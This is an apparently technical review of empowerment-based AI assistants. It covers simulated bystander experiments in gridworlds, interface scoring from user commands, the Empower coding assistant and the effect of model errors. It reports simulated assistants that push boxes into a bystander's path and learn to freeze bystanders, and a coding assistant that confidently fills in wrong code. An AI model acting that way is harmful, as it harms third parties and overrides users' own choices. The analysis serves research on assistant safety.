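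These agents still worked with the partners they had trained with. The researchers wanted agents to cope as their partners' behaviour changed during training, and say they had not explored unfamiliar partners such as humans. A later paper, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022), states that performing well with new partners is not its focus. The closest thing to a test of an empowerment-trained agent with a new partner is still Du and colleagues' user study in Lunar Lander, although those copilots kept learning during the test and also earned a reward for landing.

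An agent can respond reliably to a partner's signals and still misunderstand them. Suppose a listener has learned that symbols 1, 2 and 3 mean the red, green and blue landmarks, and moves in a different direction for each. The speaker's transfer empowerment is then $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If a new speaker assigns the same symbols to the landmarks at random, the listener still responds differently to each symbol, so transfer empowerment stays at 1.58 bits, but the listener goes to the wrong landmark two times out of three on average.

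## When a bystander shares the gridworld

Most of the assistants discussed so far shared their environment only with the person they were helping. A robot in a home or hospital also works around bystanders, such as relatives, nurses and other patients, and giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid to study this effect. They quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and researches assistive robots, as saying that patients won't use a device regularly unless it makes their caregiver's life much easier.

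Yang and colleagues posted this first version in November 2025. The 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, uses different simulated humans and new layouts, and adds an assistant that pursues the user's goal. The two versions give very different impressions of how often an empowerment-based assistant harms a bystander.

### One hallway, 110 times

In the first version, a simulated user and a simulated bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star. In some grids, they must touch a key first. They don't compete for the star and can stand on it together, but they can't move the boxes or walk through each other. Yang and colleagues first trained both humans by reinforcement learning, alongside an assistant that acted at random. They then fixed the humans' policies and trained the assistant, which couldn't see either human's goal and was rewarded based only on the user's options.

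Yang and colleagues tried four scores: an approximation of effective empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance proxy, and two of the measures that Franzmeyer and colleagues call "choice" and use in place of empowerment. All four assume that the user moves at random. They call the first score a lower bound on effective empowerment, but it can overestimate a predictable user's effective empowerment, for example that of someone who always turns left at a fork.

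In the main example, the assistant frees the trapped user by pushing a box to the right, into the hallway that the bystander needs, which lowers the bystander's empowerment and reward. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its reward gave it no incentive to. The bystander was also worse off in three other grids. In one, the assistant could only push boxes. In another, it had no body and could move any box. In the third, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps.

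Yang and colleagues then made 110 variations of the main example by moving the key and the star. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, or 96%. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there.

The walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in all 110 variations, and the assistant's score ignores goals, so the same push scored well almost every time. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show how common the problem would be in other rooms. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the layouts by hand and that disempowerment requires a bottleneck.

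### New layouts and a rival that knows the goal

The revision tests 100 layouts in each of four conditions. The grids are five cells by five, and the score covers the next three steps. The user and the bystander now follow A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route, and the user still starts trapped.

The revision compares the empowerment assistant with one that is labelled "goal inference" but is given the user's goal. This second assistant is therefore closer to the oracle in Du and colleagues' experiment, and none of the harm it does can come from guessing the goal wrongly. The table shows the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

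| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Known goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The first version argued that its results challenged the belief that goal-agnostic assistants are inherently safer than goal-directed ones, but it didn't test a goal-directed assistant. In the revision, the goal-directed assistant disempowered the bystander more often than the goal-agnostic one in every condition. With 100 layouts each, the gaps of 5 and 6 points in the first two rows could easily be chance, but the gaps of 27 and 69 points in the other two are too large to be.

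### When any loss counts

The revision calls a bystander disempowered if its empowerment is lower with the trained assistant than with one that picks its actions at random. If $\bar{\mathcal{E}}_B$ is the bystander's average empowerment, the condition is

$$\bar{\mathcal{E}}_B(\text{random assistant}) - \bar{\mathcal{E}}_B(\text{trained assistant}) > 0$$

Any positive difference counts, and the revision does not test whether the difference in an individual layout could be due to chance.

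This matters because the averages come from a limited number of random samples. Suppose the trained assistant affects the bystander no differently than the random one does, and both true averages are 3 bits. The estimates might still be 2.99 and 3.01, and which one was higher would be due to chance. About half of such layouts would then count as disempowering. In 100 of them, the count would fall between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time.

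Four of the eight rates in the table lie in that range, and the 61% is just outside it. These rates don't show that the trained assistant harms bystanders more often than the random one does, but the harm could still be real. An assistant that badly hurt the bystander in half the layouts and helped in the other half would produce the same rates.

A second evaluation with fresh random samples would help show whether the bystander's losses were real or just noise. The push-and-pull empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 56 layouts, and it would do so again in about 28 of them if the losses were only noise, or in nearly all of them if the losses were real and large. Publishing the size of the loss in each layout would be even more informative.

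Noise cannot explain the goal-directed assistant's 96%. The empowerment assistant's 31% and 27% are also too low to be pure noise, unless many layouts gave equal averages, which don't count as disempowerment. In most layouts in those two conditions, the bystander did at least as well with the empowerment assistant as with the random one.

The first version instead labelled a layout as disempowering if the user's average empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five and last five rounds of training. This rule also set no minimum size for the changes, but 106 of the 110 layouts met it, far too many to be due to chance. The main example, averaged over five training runs, also showed a clear fall in the bystander's reward.

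### The random assistant as a reference

The trained assistant and the random one have the same powers, so the difference between their results reflects what the trained assistant has learned to do with them. But the random assistant still moves boxes and gets in the way, so the comparison doesn't show whether the bystander would be better off with no assistant.

Suppose the bystander has 2 bits of empowerment when left alone, 1.5 with the random assistant and 1.7 with the trained one. The trained assistant lowers the bystander's empowerment by 0.3 bits, but this doesn't count as disempowerment under the definition because the random assistant lowers it more. Conversely, if the random assistant sometimes opens a path by accident and raises the figure to 2.4, a trained assistant that raises it to 2.2 counts as disempowering, even though the bystander has more empowerment than when alone.

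The problem is probably greatest when the assistant can freeze the bystander. For example, with two boxes that can each move in four directions, plus options to freeze and to do nothing, a random assistant chooses to freeze one time in ten. If each freeze lasts four steps, as in the first version, the bystander spends about 29% of its time frozen. A four-step freeze also covers the whole three-step horizon, so the bystander's empowerment drops to zero when the freeze begins. An assistant that never freezes anyone therefore has an advantage over the random assistant used as the reference, which may partly explain the low rate of 27%. The goal-directed assistant's 96% is more striking because the random assistant was probably freezing the bystander too.

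An assistant that does nothing would be a useful but imperfect second reference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that if inaction is the reference, an agent receives no penalty for harm that inaction would also have caused. For example, a robot standing still in a narrow hallway blocks it as a box would. Using a grid without the assistant as the reference would avoid this problem.

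Lower empowerment also isn't always a loss for the bystander. On an open five-by-five grid, a bystander in the centre can reach 21 cells within three steps, which gives it 4.39 bits of empowerment, while one in a corner can reach only 10, or 3.32 bits. If the bystander's goal is in the corner and it stays there on arrival, an assistant that clears its path lowers its average empowerment. A random assistant that keeps it stuck in the middle scores higher. In the first version's main example, the bystander's reward fell along with its empowerment, so it was actually harmed.

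### The bystander imagined by the score

In the revision's scoring model, every agent moves at random, including the bystander and the assistant itself, but the actual bystander plans a route and follows it. The researchers suggest that this mismatch explains why the empowerment assistant seldom disempowers a bystander it could freeze, because freezing a bystander that is modeled as wandering adds little to the score.

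A small example shows when this explanation works. Suppose the user can either stay put or step east, and does each half the time. The bystander stands just north of the eastern cell. If it steps into that cell, the user can't enter. A randomly moving bystander does so one time in five. The user's score over one step then depends on both the assumed bystander and the method of scoring:

| Assumed bystander | Mutual information | Counting the user's end cells |
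|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.61 bits | 1 bit |
| Always steps into the cell | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Frozen | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With a counting score, a bystander assumed to move at random makes no difference, because some of the sampled runs still end in the eastern cell. Freezing the bystander therefore gains nothing, as the researchers suggest. With mutual information, freezing it still gains 0.39 bits, because a wandering bystander makes the result of the user's moves less certain. In that case, assuming random movement weakens the motive to freeze the bystander but doesn't remove it. If the actual bystander is about to walk away, the assumption even creates a motive, because freezing appears to gain something when it doesn't.

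The assistant can also learn to freeze people without this part of the score. It trains with the actual bystander, so it can discover that freezing the bystander keeps the hallway clear and lets the user reach higher-scoring states. The random assumption affects how the score rates a given state, but not which states the user reaches.

The first version is evidence that this can happen. Its assistant, rewarded only for the user's empowerment, learned to freeze the bystander and did so more often as training went on. Yang and colleagues do not say how the bystander moved in the simulated runs used to compute the score. Their assistant did not know even the user's policy, so it probably did not know the bystander's either. If the score assumed a random bystander there too, that assumption is not enough to prevent freezing. The layout may matter more, since the first version tested freezing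 on a single hand-designed grid.

A direct test of the researchers' explanation would put a planning bystander into the score, leave everything else unchanged and count how often the assistant freezes the bystander. The revision's appendices contain no such experiment, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The test would probably take little compute. In the first version, training the user, the bystander and one assistant on one layout took 55 seconds on a single graphics card, so 100 layouts would take about an hour and a half, though a planning bystander might slow the score's computation somewhat.

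A more accurate model of the bystander could also make the result worse. In the table above, freezing a bystander that always steps into the cell gains a full bit under either score, which is more than freezing one that moves at random. A better scoring model might therefore help the assistant serve its user while giving it a stronger reason to immobilise everyone else.

When the score treats the assistant's own moves as random, it also gives the assistant much less reason to free a trapped user. Suppose two boxes trap the user in a corner, and the assistant can move any box. If the score assumed that the boxes would stay where they are, the user would get 0 bits. But in some simulated runs the assistant happens to open a path on the first step. The user can then end up in any of six cells within three steps, so a score that counts end cells gives 2.58 bits. A user in the same corner with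 no boxes nearby gets 3.32 bits, so the assistant still gains something from freeing the user.

### Rewarding the assistant for both people

Yang and colleagues also tried *joint empowerment*, which rewards the assistant for the user's empowerment plus the bystander's:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{joint}}(s) = \mathcal{E}_U(s) + \mathcal{E}_B(s)$$

They credit the idea to van der Heiden and colleagues, who define joint empowerment differently, as the most information that everyone's actions together could carry about the next state. The two definitions give different results when people share control. For the lamp that lights only when two people press different buttons, van der Heiden's measure gives 1 bit, but if each person presses at random, the sum of their separate scores is zero.

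Yang and colleagues trained assistants with the joint reward on the 110 variations of the hallway example, and compared results in the 106 where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment and reward were significantly higher with the joint assistant than with the original one, but the user's reward was significantly lower. In the original hallway layout, both people still did better with the joint assistant than with a random one.

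The paper is inconsistent about in how many layouts the bystander gained empowerment. According to the main text, the joint assistant learned to increase the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the other 48%. The appendix reverses these percentages: empowerment increased in 51 layouts, and the bystander was "still disempowered" in 55. On average, the bystander ended up 2.08% above the random baseline in the layouts with an increase and 0.59% below it in the others, though the 0.59% difference was not significant. Whichever count is right, the overall average is less than 1% above the baseline. The joint assistant mostly prevented harm to the bystander and gave it few new options.

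It's harder to explain why the user had to be worse off as a result. According to Yang and colleagues, the assistant in the hallway example could have helped the user equally well without pushing the box. The walls, boxes and starting positions are the same in every variation, so a harmless solution should usually exist, and a joint reward should favour it. Perhaps the assistant failed to find it in training, or the score covered too few future steps to reflect its value. The user's loss may therefore come from these weaknesses rather than an unavoidable conflict between the two people.

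The equal weights may also have contributed. An assistant that maximises a plain sum has no preference between giving one person 4 bits and the other none, and giving each 2 bits. It will also take 1 bit from the user whenever this gives the bystander slightly more than 1 bit. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) notes that maximising people's combined power can redistribute it between them, and leaves open whether this is undesirable. For an assistant with one designated user, a natural alternative would be to maximise the user's empowerment without letting the bystander's fall below what it would be if the assistant were absent. Giving the user more weight in the sum would be simpler, but could bring back some of the original harm.

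In an earlier, more optimistic conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) wrote that their extensions let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The November paper adds that avoiding this harm has a downside for the user, and that joint empowerment may not scale to many bystanders because the assistant would have to know what each can do.

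### Bystanders who never object

Both versions used only simulated humans, who did not adapt to the assistant. In the first version, the humans had practised with a randomly acting assistant, but their policies were fixed before the trained assistant was introduced. A simulated bystander, like the waiting human in the block gridworld, never complains about a blocked path. An assistant that responded to complaints could undo much of the harm within a few steps, but with fixed policies, a single bad push can block the bystander for the rest of the run.

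The small grids may exaggerate the problem too. On a 25-cell grid, a box that no longer traps the user is still likely to be near the bystander, whereas a larger room has more places to put it. Starting with a trapped user also means the assistant nearly always has a reason to move something. Yang and colleagues say they chose this start in the first version to show the strongest contrast, and that disempowerment can occur without it.

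## Learned estimates of empowerment tested with people

When Du and colleagues tested their Lunar Lander copilot with people, the empowerment bonus still came from simulated flights. Two later projects estimated people's influence without a simulator. One used people's commands and what happened next, and the other used a language model's predictions of what a programmer would type.

### Scoring an interface by its user's commands

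In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) studied interfaces that turn a person's signals, such as eye movements or hand gestures, into the actions of a computer or robot. The interface starts with no information about what each signal means or what the person is trying to do.

Empowerment alone is a poor guide here. A keyboard with scrambled keys gives a typist as much influence as an ordinary one, because every key still produces a different letter. The researchers therefore assumed that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them, and added a second term:

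$$I(s_t;x_t)+I(x_t;s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=I\bigl(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+1})\bigr)$$

Here $x_t$ is the person's command and $s_t$ is the state. The first term on the left measures how strongly the person's commands depend on the state, and it is low for someone pressing keys at random. The second term is effective empowerment over a one-step horizon.

A neural network estimates the sum from recordings of people using the interface. As in ESR's contrastive training, it learns to distinguish real pairs of a command and a change of state from false pairs, in which the command comes from another moment. Because the method only needs to rank interfaces, the network trains for only 1,000 steps, which is usually too few for an accurate estimate.

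The formula doesn't quite do what the researchers intended. Its first term is $H(x_t)-H(x_t\mid s_t)$ and its second is $H(x_t\mid s_t)-H(x_t\mid s_t,s_{t+1})$. Adding them cancels $H(x_t\mid s_t)$, the penalty for noisy commands. If every command has a different effect, the last entropy is zero, and the score is $H(x_t)$, the variety of the person's commands.

Suppose a typist with a four-key keyboard needs the four letters with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Typing correctly scores 1.75 bits. A confused typist who hits all four keys equally often scores 2 bits, so the confusing keyboard would score higher under an exact calculation.

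The method can still work if confusion lowers the score in some other way. For example, someone struggling with a cursor may get stuck at the edge of the screen, where several commands have the same effect. A briefly trained network may also give regular behaviour higher scores because it is easier to learn. Either way, the evidence for the score has to come from data on people.

### Recorded users and live ones

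Reddy and colleagues first applied the score to 540,000 time steps of recorded use from earlier experiments. People had typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm in two tasks, and played Lunar Lander in two studies. The rank correlation between the score and task performance averaged 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In all five datasets, the interface with the highest average score also gave the best average performance.

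Each dataset has only two or three conditions, so random guessing would pick the best interface in all five datasets up to 3% of the time. But the researchers also changed the horizon in two of them. The other three alone are less convincing, since guessing would get all three right up to 12.5% of the time.

They changed the horizon because data from their own 2018 copilot study unexpectedly showed a strongly negative correlation with the one-step horizon. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the person's commands, which left the person with little influence over the next moment but more influence later, because the lander was still flying. When they instead measured influence on the final state, using a horizon of 1,000 steps, the correlation became positive.

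Only the landing results showed that the longer horizon worked better. A designer who kept the one-step horizon could have rejected a copilot that helped people land. In a new task, a designer would have to know in advance how soon a person's commands should take effect, which Reddy and colleagues call the primary limitation on the method's generality.

In the live study, 12 people moved a cursor to targets on a screen while the interface rotated their mouse commands by some angle. In one phase, each person tried five random angles, with ten attempts at each. In another, an optimisation program used only the score to choose up to 30 angles, again with ten attempts at each. The order of the phases varied between participants.

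The program's later choices brought people to the target much faster than random angles did, and the correlation between score and performance was 0.87. People had up to six times as many attempts in the adaptive phase, so practice may explain part of the improvement. It would not explain why the program tended to settle near 0 or 180 degrees. Reddy and colleagues say that people tend to find an upside-down mouse easy to reverse mentally, and two of the 12 participants said that angles near 90 degrees were harder.

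Random rotations are a weak baseline, and no condition used empowerment without the extra term. The angles ranged from effortless to very awkward, which makes them easier to rank than a few interfaces designed to be usable, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that the score works better live than on recordings.

As in Du and colleagues' study, better performance did not clearly make participants feel more in control. On a seven-point scale, they rated "I felt in control" 4.92 on average with the adaptive interface and 4.08 with random angles, a difference that was not significant. They did notice that the adaptive system improved over time (5.83 versus 3.33, $p<0.01$).

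The first author also used the method to play Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After 200 attempts he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. This was a harder test because the interface had eight adjustable numbers instead of one, but the only user was an expert who had helped design the method.

The cursor study used no simulated humans. It trained and tested each interface with the same person, which avoided the mismatch that cloned partners created in Overcooked. The study does not show how well one person's interface would suit someone else.

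A score based on how varied a person's commands are can also mislead when the person has good reason to repeat the same one. *LIMIT* (2023), a later method that trains an interface to pass hidden information to its user, acknowledges the related problem that in some settings the user should keep acting the same way even when that information changes.

### Predictable code as low empowerment

The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, has no interface to learn. It suggests the next piece of a program, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. The training method, called Empower, cuts existing programs off at random points and has the assistant learn to write the next $i^*$ tokens (words or parts of words):

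$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\;-\log_2\hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}$$

The code so far is $\ell_{1:n}$, and $\hat{\pi}$ is a language model's estimate of how probable the next $i$ tokens are. The threshold $\eta$ limits the total surprise of the tokens the assistant adds. If each token has a probability of 90%, a threshold of 0.32 bits allows two tokens and 4 bits allows 26.

The link to empowerment is the same limit that applied to ESR. An action can't carry more information than there is uncertainty about it, so predictable text carries little. If the finished program still contains what the programmer typed, the text carries as much information as this limit allows. An unpredictable variable name then counts for as much as an equally unpredictable choice of algorithm, much as the lamp buttons counted for the person stuck in the corner.

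This calculation uses no model of the environment. The scoring model is only a guess about the programmer, and it comes from the untrained version of the assistant, which is given the code but not the problem the code should solve.

In the original paper's experiments for *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the language model Gemma-3-27B-it wrote the 4,138 training programs. The 2026 conference version describes the training data as human-written text, which the method could use but these experiments did not. Gemma also simulated the programmer. In each round, it judged a suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own, for up to 50 rounds on each of 554 competitive programming problems.

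Ellis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as the programmer. They also had this model write new training programs, so each assistant still worked with the programmer whose code it had learned from. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains assistants without an empowerment reward, ran a fuller check in a building task. It trained assistants with each of eight human models, then paired every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with models built by reinforcement learning did worst.

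### Two simulated programmers and 18 people

The table shows results for the assistant that people later used, which is based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Base is the same model without the extra training, and Base-10 and Base-20 are Base with its suggestions cut off at 10 and 20 tokens.

| Programmer | Assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Empower, threshold 0.32 | 17.6% | 67.0% |
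| Gemma | Base-10 | 6.4% | 64.9% |
| Gemma | Base | 6.4% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Empower, threshold 0.32 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Base-10 | 15.6% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Base | 17.0% | 29.7% |
| 18 people | Empower, threshold 4 | no figure | 8.08% |
| 18 people | Base-20 | no figure | 6.18% |

Empower solved the most problems with both simulated programmers. It also did so with the two other assistant models in the study, although one of those leads, 21.8% against 19.8%, was about the size of the standard error. The assistant whose suggestions were accepted most often depended on the simulated programmer. Gemma accepted Empower's suggestions most often, while Llama-3.3-70B accepted Base-10's most often, and this was true for all three assistant models.

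The original abstract reports that Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained to copy the next stretch of code. The paper's tables don't support that average. Across the three assistant models, the mean gain is between 88% and 117%, depending on the programmer and the baseline, though one pairing has a gain of 191%. The conference version's abstract leaves the figure out. The tables also have no row for a simulated programmer working alone, so they can't show whether any assistant helped it.

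In the human study, 18 people each worked on one of two short Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then with each assistant for 15 minutes. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew it. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more. The reported $p$-value of 0.015 is one-sided, and a two-sided test gives 0.031. Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

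Ellis and colleagues chose the two assistants because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them. This is a sensible way to find strong competitors, but the simulations had tested neither Base-20 nor Empower with a threshold of 4. It is therefore unknown whether these two assistants would rank the same way with simulated programmers as they did with people, or whether the gain would be the same size. The researchers do not report how many participants solved their problem with either assistant, so the large simulated gain in success cannot be compared with a result from people.

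Acceptance rate is the only measure that both settings share, and it was 67% with Gemma as the simulated programmer and 8% with people. Much of this gap probably comes from the instructions. The prompt told Gemma to accept any suggestion that helped and introduced no bug, and not to reject one for being short or minor. People saw hundreds of suggestions and could ignore them by continuing to type.

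People accepted suggestions from Empower at a 31% higher rate than those from Base-20. Treating each decision to accept or reject a suggestion as independent gives roughly the reported $p$-value of 0.0002. But the decisions came from 18 people, and one person's choices tend to be similar, so the evidence is probably weaker than that.

People also accepted fewer suggestions from Empower, despite its higher acceptance rate. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and Base-20 about 333, so people accepted roughly 17 from Empower and 21 from Base-20. Base-20's suggestions were also nearly twice as long. People deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 12.9 with Base-20. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, though, people deleted a larger share of Empower's text (22%) than of Base-20's (16%).

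People may well prefer an assistant that interrupts less and leaves them less to clean up. Ellis and colleagues attribute this preference to the empowerment objective, which trained the assistant to stop when it was unsure. But the study did not include an assistant that simply made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people might have liked that just as much.

Preference is weak evidence of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude gave thumbs-up ratings at above-average rates to conversations flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The paper suggests that short-term preferences may be a poor training signal, but also that people may simply want to defer. For the coding study, a more direct measure would be how many of the important choices in the final program came from the participant. The programs that participants wrote alone would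 be a starting point for comparison.

### When the predictable line is wrong

One of the two problems in the study shows how a wrong prediction could mislead the assistant. A player walks around a square grid, and the program must report when the player steps into lava. The problem numbers rows and columns from 1, but Python numbers list items from 0, so a programmer who stores the player's position as given, in `r` and `c`, has to look up the square with `grid[r-1][c-1]`.

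Suppose the predictor, which isn't given the problem, assigns a probability of 90% to the more common `grid[r][c]` and only 5% to `grid[r-1][c-1]`. The first has a surprise of 0.15 bits, well below both thresholds, so the assistant learns to fill it in from training programs that contain it. The second has a surprise of 4.32 bits, above both thresholds, so the assistant never learns to suggest the whole expression.

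The assistant then offers this programmer `grid[r][c]` as an obvious completion. In the problem's example, the player's first move is to row 2, column 3 of a three-by-three grid. The suggested code tries to read a fourth column and crashes. On a larger grid, it could check the wrong square, one row down and one column to the right, without raising an error.

A poor predictor makes the assistant more cautious on average, because the predictor's average surprise is never lower than the true entropy. If half of all programmers at this point want each version, the choice has an entropy of 1 bit, while the predictor's average surprise is 2.24 bits. However, Empower applies its threshold to each training program separately. Half of the programs would score 0.15 bits and train the assistant to take over a choice that belongs to the programmer. If one language model wrote all the training programs,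 the mix would reflect that model's habits instead of what programmers want.

The project page for *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* shows Empower and the baseline, Base-20, working on the lava problem. According to the page, Base-20's suggestions were often based on wrong assumptions about what the user intended. Empower's threshold should remove many such guesses, but not those the predictor is confident about.

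Participants passed over more than nine in ten suggestions, so a wrong one usually took only a moment of their attention. Ellis and colleagues also propose assistants that would carry out a person's predictable actions automatically. Such an assistant would write `grid[r][c]` without asking, and the programmer would have to find the mistake afterwards.

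## How a wrong dynamics model changes what the assistant does

The coding assistant in the last section could go wrong because it modeled a programmer poorly. An assistant can also model the environment poorly, as in the corner example, where the map was missing a wall. Some of these errors don't change what the assistant does, while others leave a person trapped. Simple mathematics shows how to tell them apart, and some evidence comes from experiments in which single agents used learned dynamics models to compute their own empowerment.

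### What a limited error can cost

Suppose the assistant estimates a score for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Let $V(a)$ be the true score of action $a$ and $\hat V(a)$ the estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than $e$. If $\hat a$ is the action the assistant chooses and $a^*$ is the best one, then:

1. $V(\hat a) \ge \hat V(\hat a) - e$, because the estimate is at most $e$ too high.
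2. $\hat V(\hat a) - e \ge \hat V(a^*) - e$, because the assistant chose the highest estimate.
3. $\hat V(a^*) - e \ge V(a^*) - 2e$, because the estimate is at most $e$ too low.

The chosen action is therefore at most $2e$ worse than the best, and the loss can be that large. For example, if the true values of two actions are 1 bit and 0.6 bits, errors of 0.2 bits in opposite directions make both estimates 0.8 bits, and the assistant may pick the worse action and lose 0.4 bits.

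The assistant will also choose correctly if the best action's score exceeds every other action's by more than $2e$, where $e$ is the largest error in any estimate. In the corner example, opening one exit raises the person's one-step score from 0 bits to 1, so the assistant will prefer this to doing nothing as long as every estimate is off by less than half a bit. The map with the missing wall caused an error of a full bit, which is too large for this guarantee to apply.

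In reinforcement learning, the assistant adds up scores over many steps, so the errors add up too. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the loss is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$, or $20e$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. This bound assumes the assistant learns in the real environment and only its reward comes from the wrong model.

### Why the chosen action tends to look too good

Errors that average out to zero can still mislead an assistant that picks the move with the highest estimate. Suppose it has ten block moves to choose from, all truly worth 0.8 bits, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The highest of the ten estimates will average 1.11 bits, because the assistant has usually overestimated the move it ranks first. With 100 moves, the highest estimate averages 1.30 bits.

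Errors in the assistant's scores do no harm when all the moves are equally good. But if the assistant has ten such moves and a better one worth 1 bit, which it scores perfectly, at least one of the ten will look better than the best move about 82% of the time. With one such move instead of ten, this would happen 16% of the time. Giving an assistant more actions that it understands poorly can therefore make its choices worse.

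Empowerment estimates also tend to be too high when the assistant has seen few examples. Suppose a person has two buttons, and a lamp lights half the time whichever one they press. They have no control over the lamp, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If the assistant has seen each button pressed only twice and treats the results as the true odds, its estimate will average 0.29 bits. One time in eight, one button will have lit the lamp twice and the other not at all, and the assistant will estimate the person's empowerment at 1 bit.

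Salge and Polani's point that an undertrained model lowers the score applies to a model that treats its own uncertainty as noise. The assistant with the lamp instead takes a small sample at face value. It also can't easily protect itself by relying on a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) points out that such a bound takes an exponential number of samples unless one makes assumptions about the distribution.

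### Small errors over a longer horizon

Franzmeyer and colleagues' entropic choice measures how uncertain an agent's later state is, and it changes only a little when the model is slightly wrong. Let $d$ be the model's error per step, measured as *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probability of any set of next states under the model and its probability in the real environment.

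The model and the real environment can be run side by side from the same state, with the same behaviour. While they agree on the current state, one can match their random outcomes so that they separate on the next step with probability at most $d$. The chance that they have separated after $n$ steps is therefore at most $nd$.

The model's final state therefore matches the real one except with probability $nd$ or less. Someone who knows the model's final state needs at most $h(nd)$ bits to learn whether the real one differs, where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. If it does differ, they need at most $\log_2(S-1)$ bits to learn which of the other $S-1$ states it is. The two entropies can therefore differ by no more than

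$$nd\,\log_2(S-1) + h(nd)$$

as long as $nd$ is at most $1 - 1/S$.

For a grid with 25 states and an error of 1% per step, the limit is about 0.33 bits over three steps and 1.08 bits over 12. At three steps, a lead of 1 bit is safe, because errors of 0.33 bits in both estimates can close a gap of at most 0.66 bits. At 12 steps, an error in just one estimate could erase the lead. The model would need an error below about 0.4% per step to protect a 1-bit lead over 12 steps.

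These limits describe the worst case, in which the missing probability spreads evenly over every other state. In an open five-by-five grid, a person in a corner can reach only ten cells within three steps, so the three-step limit falls from 0.33 bits to 0.29 if the model gets walking distances right. Opening an exit is also often worth more than 1 bit over a longer horizon, because the person has time to reach more cells.

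A model can also be trained to recover from its own mistakes. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) describes a method in which the model runs in parallel with the environment and learns to predict the next real state even from states it has predicted wrongly. The paper's analysis covers deterministic environments and actions chosen without looking at the state. The block gridworld, as Du and colleagues describe it, seems to be deterministic, and random rollouts like AvE's choose actions without looking at the state. According to the paper, the method's advantage does not hold for noisy environments in general.

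Reducing a model's error can take a great deal of data. In a synthetic control task, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measured how errors fell as the training set grew. According to the fitted curves, ten times as much data reduces the error in predicted rewards by 89%, but the error in predicted next states by only 22%. At that rate, halving the dynamics error would take roughly 550 times as much data.

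An empowerment reward depends on the dynamics, so learning it could be closer to the slow case than the fast one. But the environment in this experiment was a randomly generated neural network, and a room with doors and blocks could be much easier to learn.

### A false door

Discrete choice, which counts the states an agent can reach, has no such protection. Suppose a person is locked in a five-cell room, with another 16 cells behind the door, and the model wrongly assigns a one-in-a-million chance to the person walking through the closed door. If the horizon is long enough for the person to reach every cell, discrete choice rises from 5 to 21, or from 2.32 bits to 4.39. The same error changes entropic choice over 12 steps by less than 0.0003 bits.

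The assistant already counts the cells behind the door as reachable, so it expects to gain nothing by unlocking the door. It may leave the person locked in and spend its time on a trivial improvement elsewhere.

Learned models can easily make this kind of mistake, because many neural networks give every possible outcome at least a tiny probability. A designer could tell the assistant to ignore transitions with a probability below some cut-off, but the assistant would then treat some possible outcomes as impossible. With a cut-off of 1%, it would treat a stiff door that opens on one push in 200 as a wall.

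Counting the end states of random runs, as AvE does in the gridworld, has a similar effect to a cut-off. In a set of 1,000 runs of 12 steps, there is at most about a 1% chance that the one-in-a-million passage would turn up at all. But if the model gave the person a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt, some of the runs would almost certainly end on the wrong side of the door.

### Two entropies, two errors

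Both entropies in mutual information, $H(S)$ and $H(S \mid A)$, can be wrong, so the limits above double to 0.66 bits over three steps and 2.16 bits over 12. The same limits apply to empowerment, because if two quantities never differ by more than some amount, neither do their maximums. With errors this large, a 1-bit lead is not guaranteed to survive even over three steps.

The errors in the two entropies may cancel. Suppose the model includes a lamp that flickers at random, although the real lamp is always off. Both entropies rise by 1 bit, so their difference, the mutual information, is still correct, but entropic choice is 1 bit too high.

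Other modeling errors affect only one of the entropies. Suppose a person uses both branches of a fork equally often, but the model wrongly gives each command a 10% chance of leading to the other branch. Entropic choice stays at the correct 1 bit, but mutual information drops to 0.53 bits. So the safer measure depends on the kind of modeling error.

### Errors that change the ranking

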